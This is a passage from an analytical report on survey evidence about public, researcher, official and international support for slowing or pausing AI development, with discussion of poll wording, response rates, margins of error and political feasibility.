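The most useful evidence would come from asking large samples of both parties the same pause question several times. Pew could repeat its February 2026 survey to see whether the gap between the parties has changed on its question about the pace of AI. With more than 2,000 people from each party, it could detect a change of about 4.5 points in that gap. YouGov's polls can detect only changes more than twice as large.

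The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already has a suitable design. It has repeated some of its questions within 2026, and it breaks down the answers by party, age and use of AI. It also seems to use a fixed record of each person's party. Otherwise, if Republicans who disliked AI began calling themselves independents, the gap between the parties would grow even if nobody changed their mind about AI. However, only another round of the survey could show what happened in September.

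Even a clear widening of the partisan gap wouldn't show that politicians had caused it. A split-sample experiment could test that by telling a random half of respondents that Trump opposes slowing AI, then asking everyone about the same pause. If hearing this lowered support among Republicans and raised it among Democrats, the president's position would be dividing them.

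## What do AI researchers, company staff, officials and other occupations say?

In 2023, AI researchers were split almost evenly between wanting faster and slower progress. Researchers expect more good from AI than the public does and are less willing to see governments hold it back, although both groups worry about many of the same harms. Many researchers and company employees have signed open letters calling for a pause or a more deliberate pace, but signatures can't show how common that view is in a profession. Local politicians in the United States became much more supportive of AI regulation between 2022 and 2023.

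### The speed researchers would choose

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before in one of six leading AI research outlets. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 675 of them answered a question about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
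|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In total, 38% preferred faster progress and 35% slower. Both shares come from the same sample, so the margin of error for the lead of one share *a* over another share *b* is:

margin for the lead = 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / n)

With 675 respondents this comes to about 6 points, so a lead of less than 4 points is a statistical tie.

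In the Public First poll that March, 33% of Americans wanted to slow AI development, close to the share of researchers who wanted slower progress. The groups differed more on speeding up AI, which only 11% of the public wanted. The comparison is loose because Public First asked what should happen, while AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic.

AI Impacts also told the researchers to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That removes the objection that less careful rivals would take the lead. Fewer than 35% would probably have favoured one country or one company slowing down alone.

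Many of those who did not want slower progress still saw serious danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 58% of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. By the overlap calculation used earlier, at least 23% of researchers saw that much risk and still did not prefer slower progress, assuming that the 675 were typical of the whole sample. The benefits they expected may be one reason, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Some may also have preferred a different remedy. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, and doing so need not slow other AI work.

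Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey's extinction questions framed the issue. Social scientists at University College London (UCL) complain that the survey treats researchers as forecasters and comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. These objections apply mainly to the predictions. The question about speed asked for a preference, mentioned no danger and offered equal numbers of faster and slower options. Its result also did not help a sponsor who wanted to show that experts support a slowdown.

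### What newer surveys add

The UCL group ran its own larger survey in June and July 2024, with a final sample of 4,260 researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten were against and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), so about three in ten took neither side.

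Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, would have raised the 29%, because agreeing meant supporting development "as quickly as possible". But people can easily reject that without wanting AI to develop more slowly than it does now. The four in ten who disagreed probably include some researchers who would have chosen "current speed" in the AI Impacts survey, so the two results are compatible and don't show that support for slowing down grew.

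About half of the UCL respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as humans at most tasks, was inevitable. These researchers were much more likely than others to want the fastest possible development, perhaps because some of them saw little point in delaying something that would arrive anyway. Only 5% of them named extinction or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable.

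O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. This is compatible with the 58% in the AI Impacts survey, since a person can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The UCL group also counted worries about control, safety, advanced AI and human disempowerment separately, and including all of these would raise the 3% to as much as 12%. The main worry was the speed of development for 1.6% of researchers, and that progress might stall or pause for 1.0%.

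The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked more directly about a halt in a survey of 475 people, published in March 2025. Designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit was the priority for 77%, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Few people would argue for an unacceptable balance, so this question resembles the easy choices between care and haste in polls of the public. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a notable minority wanted to halt AGI research until there were ways to control such systems fully, while the majority either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. These objections differ because someone who doubts enforcement might welcome a halt that inspectors could verify.

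For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. They disagreed about how to govern it and when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.

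Other recent expert studies mostly collect predictions. In spring 2026, for example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a panel about AI's likely effects on the United States over 20 years. The AI Impacts and UCL figures on preferred speed date from 2023 and 2024, and Tech Brew notes that the UCL survey preceded reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The 27% who liked the "current speed" in October 2023 were judging the speed at that time, so if progress has since accelerated and their preferences haven't changed, they would now want a slowdown.

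### The same questions for researchers and the public

Researchers and the public differ more about AI's benefits than about its harms. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers several questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Of the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public did. Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those working in Britain answered in broadly the same way as the rest.

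This difference would explain why researchers are less keen on restraint, since people who expect large benefits have more to lose from a delay. Another study, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's effects. In it, 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The public was more likely to be sceptical (25%, compared with 10% of the scientists).

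The gap between AI experts and the public may be smaller on regulation in general. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the American public with 1,013 AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

AI researchers and the American public were far apart on a specific restriction. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel from its own point of view, as humans do.

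| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |
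| Developers should start building in safeguards now | 68% agree | 85% agree |

Each person rated a random seven of 14 statements, so each percentage is based on roughly 290 researchers or 410 members of the public. The margins of error are about 6 and 5 points respectively, far too small to account for the gaps in the first three rows. The public was also significantly more supportive of governments discouraging the development of such AI, though neither group had a majority in favor.

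The median respondent in both groups thought it as likely as not that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050, so different expectations can't explain the disagreement. Some of the disagreement on regulation is about timing. Since 40% of researchers opposed regulating now and 78% rejected the idea of never regulating, at least 18% must have opposed regulating now but wanted to leave the option open for later. Among the public, 59% believed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of researchers.

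The public's 31% support for a ban is surprisingly low, given that the Sentience Institute found 57% to 66% support for banning the development of sentient AI later in 2024. Leaving out people who took no side would raise the 31% only to 43%, so most of the difference must have another cause. One possible explanation is that the survey with the lower figure also asked at length about the rights and duties of such systems, which may have made them seem less alarming.

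### Who answers surveys of experts

Most AI researchers invited to take these surveys do not respond. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents had less-cited work than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. Such surveys may therefore under-represent the company researchers whose work a pause would interrupt. A high response rate does not guarantee a representative sample either. More than half of the experts on AGI safety and governance invited to take GovAI's *New Survey* responded, but the organisers had hand-picked them.

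| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| GovAI | 92 | 51 | 55% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The 4% in the table is based only on those whose answers they analysed.

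A low response rate does harm only if the people who stay away think differently. When a share *r* of those invited respond, the error in a percentage is:

error = (1 − *r*) × (percentage among respondents − percentage among non-respondents)

If respondents and non-respondents differed by 10 points, the error would be 8.5 points at AI Impacts' response rate and 9.6 points at UCL's, so tripling or quadrupling a very low response rate barely reduces the error. The true share of researchers who wanted slower progress in 2023 could then have been as low as 26% or as high as 43%, depending on whether non-respondents were less or more likely to want it.

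AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection by paying respondents $50 and revealing little about the subject in its invitations, so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be more likely to reply. Only about one in ten respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. This seems to have had little effect on the results for one related question, since senior and junior researchers were about equally likely to see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. No such comparison is available for how fast respondents wanted AI to progress. O'Donovan and colleagues say that some self-selection is likely in their survey.

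### What a signature shows

Self-selection is much stronger in open letters than in surveys. A survey also counts respondents who disagree, so it can report the percentage who agree. A letter counts only its signatories, and doesn't distinguish people who disagree with it from those who have never heard of it or dislike signing things. The 31,810 signatures on the March 2023 letter therefore can't be converted into a share of AI researchers, and many of the signatories were not researchers.

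Weeks before it published the letter, the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in the industry, presumably starting with those it thought might agree.

Some signatories did not expect a pause, or even want one. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

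They signed anyway because they wanted someone to pay attention. Alan Winfield hoped to reach regulators, who he thought would achieve more than a thousand signatures could. Peter Reiner, who did favour a pause, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be careful, which they might need because a company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage. Other signatories wanted to warn the public. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter described, and their concerns ranged from misinformation to lost jobs and the concentration of power.

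All the signatories who replied agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, so the letter is better evidence that its signatories supported a slowdown than that they supported the pause it asked for. But three-quarters of those contacted did not reply, and the sample leaned towards people connected with MIT. Signatories who fully supported the letter may have been too busy campaigning to answer students' emails, or they may have been the most eager to talk.

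Refusing to sign is just as hard to interpret. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes AI ethics researchers who were outraged by the 2023 "pause letters", its name for both the March letter and the later statement on extinction risk, which did not ask for a pause. It says the letters dealt with superintelligence, and it reports the complaint that some leading signatories were company executives who could have paused development themselves. Someone who rejected either text for such reasons might still have welcomed slower development. Professional norms may also have kept some researchers from signing. According to AAAI (2025), academic AI researchers have generally avoided speculating about the distant future, a norm that those who signed the pause letter broke.

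### Company staff

The same limits apply to *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. If 10,000 people were eligible to sign, 1,100 signatures would be 11% of them, but only about 2% if 50,000 were eligible. Even if the total were known, the share who signed might differ from the share who agree, because employees may keep quiet for fear of annoying their employer, or sign because their colleagues have. The letter does show that some people inside AI companies want a more deliberate pace. To find out how widespread that view is, a company would have to let an independent pollster ask all its staff anonymously, with an option to say no.

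In October 2026, Anthropic published surveys of its own employees and American adults. They mainly compared what each group expected AI to be able to do by 2030, and employees expected much more. This is weak evidence of how fast employees want AI to progress, since people who expect rapid progress may welcome or dread it.

The UCL survey gives a partial view of company researchers, because 23% of its respondents worked in industry or the public sector. Those in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but about as likely as academics to want limits on the data that companies use to train AI. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) also reports that researchers in general would rather involve the public "downstream, not upstream". They seem more comfortable with public influence over how people use AI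 than over which AI gets built, and a pause is a decision about what gets built.

O'Donovan and colleagues expect such surveys to become harder to conduct as AI research moves from universities to companies, which have reasons to be secretive. The opinions of the people best placed to slow AI down may therefore become the least known.

### Officials and policy experts

Hatz and colleagues asked elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. The survey had 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023.

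| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

For random samples of this size, the margin of error for a change in overall support would be about 6 points, a third of the increase. In November 2022, 82% of the public already supported regulation, so officials were mostly catching up with the public, though the two groups were asked different questions.

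The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. Joe Biden was president during both waves, so a change of president can't explain the narrowing, though it probably explains some later shifts in the public's trust. The two parties' officials already had similar expectations about most of AI's effects and disagreed mainly about what government should do.

Hatz and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect further jumps in support as AI advances, but their two surveys are weak evidence for this. As with the surveys of the public, ChatGPT's release, the open letter and the news coverage all came between the two waves. Support that starts at 74% also has little room for more 18-point rises.

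The survey had no question about a pause. The closest policy on its list was regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, which 72% thought would benefit the country. Such rules apply to products and might not affect the development of new models. Of the officials surveyed, 52% said they would not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Members of Congress, who could legislate for a pause, face different pressures and hear from more lobbyists, so their views may well differ.

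Foreign policy specialists are pessimistic about governments' ability to cope with AI. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only 5% of respondents expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI development, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These findings could support either slowing AI until institutions are ready or speeding up the institutions, and the published takeaways don't show which the experts would prefer.

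### Scientists who use AI

Researchers in other fields seem much less enthusiastic about AI than those who develop it. *Nature* surveyed 1,907 scientists, and BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026) reports that almost 48% felt negative about AI and 30% positive. Asked about using tools such as chatbots to help analyse data and scientific papers, 63% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The UCL figure of 9% comes from a broader question two years earlier, so the comparison is rough. Scientists with strong feelings may also have been more likely to respond.

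Almost 60% of the scientists nevertheless believed they would fall behind if they did not use AI in their work. A scientist who adopts AI to keep up with competitors is in much the same position as a company that fears pausing alone, and might welcome a rule that applied to everyone.

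## How do countries differ?

Americans, Australians and Canadians are among the people most worried about AI. Indians and South Koreans worry much less, but random samples suggest that few are enthusiastic and most have mixed feelings or no firm view. Large majorities in both worried and hopeful countries want AI handled carefully. Outside the United States, the clearest evidence on support for halting or banning AI comes from Britain.

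### The same question in several countries

Comparing different polls from different countries can be misleading. Support for a pause among Americans in 2023 ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the question, so a 20-point gap between two countries' polls might come entirely from the questions. Answers to a single questionnaire are safer to compare, although translation may make a word stronger or weaker, and pollsters often reach people in different ways in different countries.

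GovAI's survey of early 2023 covered 4,000 Americans and 9,350 people in ten European countries. Dreksler and colleagues found that 92% of the Europeans and 91% of the Americans agreed that AI requires careful management. These similar figures are weak evidence that Europeans and Americans think alike, because a statement that nine in ten people accept can hardly reveal differences between countries.

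Agreement in Europe had been 88% in the 2017 Eurobarometer, and the share who "totally agree" rose from 53% then to 68% in GovAI's survey. Much of the American rise may have come from undecided people making up their minds, but the European rise did not, since the share answering "don't know" stayed about the same. Some of the European increase may come from differences between the surveys. Eurobarometer also asked about robots and interviewed people face to face, while GovAI surveyed people online in fewer countries and left out those who failed two attention checks.

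Google and the polling company Ipsos asked a more revealing question in a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports what respondents who had heard of AI expected it to do to society in the long term. All respondents also described their feelings about AI in their own words, and coders sorted the answers into groups. The last column of the table gives the share who expressed worry.

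| Country | AI will be mostly good | Mostly bad | Either, depending on what happens | Expressed worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18% | 14% | 43% | 31% |
| Canada | 20% | 15% | 39% | 33% |
| France | 18% | 14% | 42% | 31% |
| United States | 21% | 17% | 40% | 30% |
| South Korea | 23% | 8% | 60% | 14% |
| Brazil | 38% | 7% | 41% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 4% | 48% | 11% |
| India | 51% | 8% | 26% | 9% |

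In 2019, the French answered almost exactly like the Australians, Canadians and Americans, so the divide was not between English speakers and everyone else. South Koreans were only slightly more likely than Americans to expect mostly good effects, but they expected less harm and more often said that the outcome would depend on what happens.

Kelley and colleagues warn that their online panels don't represent the general population, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria. The Indian respondents were 30 years old on average, and 70% were men. About 98% of them had heard of AI, compared with 94% of the Americans. In a random sample six years later, only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans, so the online Indian sample was unusual.

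### Less worried, but not much more excited

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed a random sample of 28,333 people, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through a probability-based panel in Australia. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited.

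About half of adults were mainly concerned about AI in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives 16% for South Korea and 19% for India. Concern was about equally high in the first five countries even though Pew surveyed Americans and Australians through panels, telephoned Italians and Greeks, and visited Brazilians at home. This suggests that the interview method is not the main reason countries differ, although people may sound more cheerful to an interviewer than on a web form.

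Indians were not especially excited, however. Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, notes that concern outweighed excitement in every country in Pew's survey except Israel and South Korea. Since 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, fewer than 19% can have been mainly excited, compared with 10% of Americans. The two countries differed by 31 points on concern but by less than 9 on excitement. At least 62% of Indians gave neither answer, because they felt both emotions equally or had no view.

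Pew repeated the question between February and June 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), the median share who were more concerned than excited was 37%. That is three points higher than in 2025, but the 2026 survey added 12 countries, which can change the median even if opinions stay the same.

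*Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency АПН, lists Pew's most concerned countries as Australia (53%), the United States (52%), Brazil (52%) and Canada (50%). With roughly 1,300 people per country, the margin of error for a difference between two countries is about 4 points, so these four are effectively tied. More people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in only five countries. One of them was Bangladesh, where just 10% were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, so more than 80% must have given neither answer.

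Older people are still more likely than the young to be mainly concerned about AI, but АПН reports that recent increases in concern came from young people, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Gallup found a similar change among American adults under 30. Because the change extends beyond the United States, events in American politics are unlikely to be the whole cause.

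A Gallup survey seems to contradict Pew's, which came out the same month. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

The wording could explain much of the contradiction. "Excited" is stronger than "positive", and "concerned" is weaker than "negative". Someone who finds AI useful but worries about their children's jobs could count as positive for Gallup and as concerned for Pew. The two pollsters agree more on where worry is highest. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries, despite the general optimism.

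GZERO Media (2026) reports a similar pattern in another pollster's international survey from mid-2026. People in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic. In the United States and Canada, people expecting AI to make society worse outnumbered those expecting it to improve society by the widest margin. Many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

### Halting and banning AI in Britain

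Britons are nervous about AI even by the standards of rich countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the latest 32-country Ipsos AI Monitor, 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across those countries. Only 29% of Britons said such products excited them.

Most British polls about restraining AI ask about superintelligence or particular rules, but in 2024 the British firm Public First asked Britons about a ban on new AI research, as it had asked Americans in March 2023. Public First (2024) found majorities for several rules, including labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for AI companies. The research ban was the only policy it tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one. Americans had also rejected this ban, the broadest kind.

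However, only 21% of Britons told Public First that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The remaining 79% include people who were unsure. Forty percent said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create one, so many respondents were judging a project they had just learned about.

In 2025, YouGov polled Britons for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", 74% supported turning the government's AI Safety Institute into a regulator, and 71% supported a licensing regime. In the TIME article *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, Perrigo (2025) presented the results as evidence that the public wanted far stricter rules than the government did.

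The word "quick" makes the 73% hard to interpret. That figure could include both people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it if companies developed it slowly. Support was also almost the same for a halt, a regulator and licences, although these would restrict companies to very different degrees. As in the American AIMS survey of 2023, many respondents may have been approving of caution in general.

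YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry rose again in September 2026. It came out in a week of prominent warnings about AI, so the increase may not have lasted.

Outside Britain and the US, most survey questions concern how people feel about AI. The two Ipsos surveys of 2019 included questions about banning AI as a whole and banning governments' use of AI and facial recognition, but both surveys predate ChatGPT and neither ban resembles a pause.

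### Income and jobs

Pew found that concern was especially common in high-income countries. People there more often have office jobs that a chatbot might do, and they depend less on new technology for basic improvements such as access to a doctor. АПН reports that 76% of Australians and South Koreans and 71% of Americans expected AI to cost jobs. In Nigeria, 27% expected AI to create more jobs and 26% expected it to destroy more.

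More South Koreans were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned, even though they were as likely as Australians to expect it to destroy jobs and the most likely of all to expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%). Brazil is an exception in the other direction, a middle-income country where people were as concerned as in the United States.

Economic growth might explain these exceptions better than income does. South Korea became rich within living memory, through industries built on new technology, while Brazil has had long periods of slow growth. People who have seen technology raise their living standards may expect more from AI. With so few countries, though, many other theories could also fit.

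Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* offers some support for the idea that economic growth makes people more optimistic about AI. In its survey of 30 countries, excitement tended to be highest where most people expected AI to benefit their economy, as in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. But expecting benefits from AI and being excited about it overlap, so this pattern doesn't show that growth caused the optimism.

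### Trust in government

Most people in most countries trust their own government to regulate AI, but the share varies widely. In Pew's 2025 survey, it was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Concern about AI was also among the highest in the United States and Greece, and among the lowest in India. Within countries, people enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their government to regulate it.

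Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", whereas Pew asked about regulating it effectively. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, reports trust figures that appear to come from the Ipsos survey: 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States. The Pew and Ipsos results for Indonesia differ by only two points, although Pew interviewed people face to face and Ipsos surveyed them online, so an unusual online sample can't account for the high trust there.

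Trust in government could reduce worry, since a risk is less frightening if someone competent is dealing with it. But people who like AI may also assume it will be easy to govern, and people in some countries may hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger. In the United States, Democrats' trust fell when a new president took office, and they also became more concerned about AI relative to Republicans. This fits the idea that distrust adds to worry, although Democrats may also have disliked the new administration's closeness to AI companies.

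### What people hear about AI

Kelley and colleagues suggest that media stories about threats from AI could help explain the worry they found in Australia, Canada and the United States. One American wrote that in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly". Their respondents most often learned about AI from social media (45%), television reports (42%) and films or television shows (40%), while only 13% mentioned using products with AI.

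The evidence for news coverage as an explanation is weaker. Kelley and colleagues cite an analysis that found *New York Times* coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Language can't be the main explanation either, because Nigerians took the 2019 survey in English and were among the most hopeful. These comparisons predate ChatGPT, and coverage may have become more negative since.

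How much people have heard about AI also does not explain the differences. Awareness and worry both tend to be higher in richer countries, but Pew found in 2025 that within countries, younger and better-educated people had heard more about AI and were generally less concerned. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over.

People who have heard more about AI are not necessarily more worried about it, even if countries with higher awareness are. Rich countries could have more news about AI and be more worried for a separate reason, such as the kinds of jobs people have. The pattern across countries also has exceptions. In the 2026 figures, more than half of people in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 48% in the United States, yet none of the three was among Pew's most concerned countries.

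### Answering styles and samples

Countries may also differ because their people use survey answers differently. Kelley and colleagues note that Indian panels are known for giving answers that seem socially desirable, and advise reading Indian optimism with this in mind. The Ipsos Monitor is especially likely to be affected by such habits because it asks people to agree or disagree with statements. On average across 30 countries, 52% said AI products excited them and 53% said they made them nervous, so at least 5% agreed with both.

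Subtracting one answer from the other removes most of this effect. Suppose that *N* per cent of a country is really nervous and *E* per cent is really excited, and that a habit of agreeing adds *s* points to each figure:

(*N* + *s*) − (*E* + *s*) = *N* − *E*

In Britain the two figures are 62% and 29%, a gap of 33 points, while the average country is almost evenly split. British pessimism is probably real, because a general reluctance to agree with statements would make both figures low, and Britons' nervousness is 12 points above the average.

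Pew's question avoids this problem, because respondents choose between concern, excitement and an equal mixture. Some people may choose the middle option by habit, which may be why 60% of South Koreans said in 2019 that AI's effects would depend on what happens. In Pew's question, this habit would shrink the shares choosing concern and excitement but would not normally change which is larger. Excitement was ahead in South Korea, while concern led by 50% to 10% in the United States, so a preference for the middle can't fully explain the difference between the two countries.

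How pollsters find respondents matters more. In the 2019 online sample, Indians who expected AI to be mostly good outnumbered those who expected it to be mostly bad by more than six to one. When Pew interviewed a random sample of Indians in person in 2025, concern was slightly more common than excitement. Indonesians are among the most excited about AI in the Ipsos surveys, but concern was also more common than excitement among them in Pew's. Some of the difference comes from the questions asked, and opinion may have changed since 2019. But in a country where many people are poor or live in villages, an online panel mostly reaches the young, educated city dwellers who like AI most.

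Online samples therefore exaggerate Asian enthusiasm, but the difference in worry also appears in Pew's random samples, where Americans were about two and a half times as likely as Indians to be mainly concerned about AI. Income and trust in government seem the most promising explanations for the remaining difference, though Indians may also become more worried as more of them hear about AI.

### Enthusiasm and the demand for rules

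People in countries where more of the public is hopeful about AI also want companies to develop technology carefully. In the 2019 Google and Ipsos survey, 82% of respondents said it was very or extremely important for large technology companies to weigh the pros and cons before releasing new technologies, and 81% said the same of following a responsible process to develop AI products. Kelley and colleagues found this concern in all eight countries, although the share expecting AI to be mostly good ranged from 18% to 51%.

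These questions were about companies' own conduct, and few people would call responsibility unimportant, so the answers are a poor measure of demand for regulation. High trust in government is also a poor measure. An Indian who trusts the government to regulate AI might want strict new rules, expecting them to work, or might be satisfied with existing rules. An American who distrusts the government might want stricter rules or think them pointless.

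Enthusiasm may be more closely linked to wanting AI to advance faster. Ipsos (2026), a 21-country survey for Google published in January 2026, reports that respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google has an interest in that result, and respondents were choosing between progress and existing industries, not between progress and safety. Someone could accept AI replacing travel agents and still want a pause on superintelligence. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment came closer to testing the choice between progress and safety. Across its seven countries combined, respondents preferred policies that promoted safety to those that promoted innovation.

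Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in many of the 30 countries in the Ipsos Monitor, more people agreed in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Worry about AI remains, however, and growing optimism needn't mean that fewer people want rules.

Countries also differ in whom they trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that, across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. When Pew asked the question in seven middle-income countries in 2026, China ranked first with a median of 43%, followed by the United States at 35% and the European Union at 34%. Trust in China was among the highest in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The ranking changed mainly because Pew surveyed a different group of countries,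 though Pew researcher Moira Fagan says that views of China have also improved in many middle-income countries. A global pause supervised mainly by Western governments might therefore meet more distrust in parts of Asia than one that China helped to run, even among people who would welcome a pause.

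## Does majority support make a slowdown politically feasible?

Majority support makes a slowdown possible, but not likely in the near future. In June 2026 only 1% of American voters called AI the country's biggest issue. The public trusts neither party on AI. A pause would also need either the consent of a president who opposes strict regulation or a very large majority in Congress. Opposition to local data centres has had more effect, because voters in dozens of towns could act on it themselves in the November elections.

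The argument that majority support makes a slowdown politically feasible depends on four claims: most people want AI slowed, enough of them care about it to change how they vote, at least one party expects to gain by acting, and the country's institutions can turn that support into law. Polls give fairly good evidence for the first claim, at least for a slowdown in general, but much weaker evidence for the other three.

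### How often majorities get their way

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had clearly shifted. Policy then moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and didn't change in most of the rest. It followed opinion more closely after large shifts and on prominent issues. The share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast has risen by perhaps 6 to 12 points since 2023, which is not a large shift by the study's standard.

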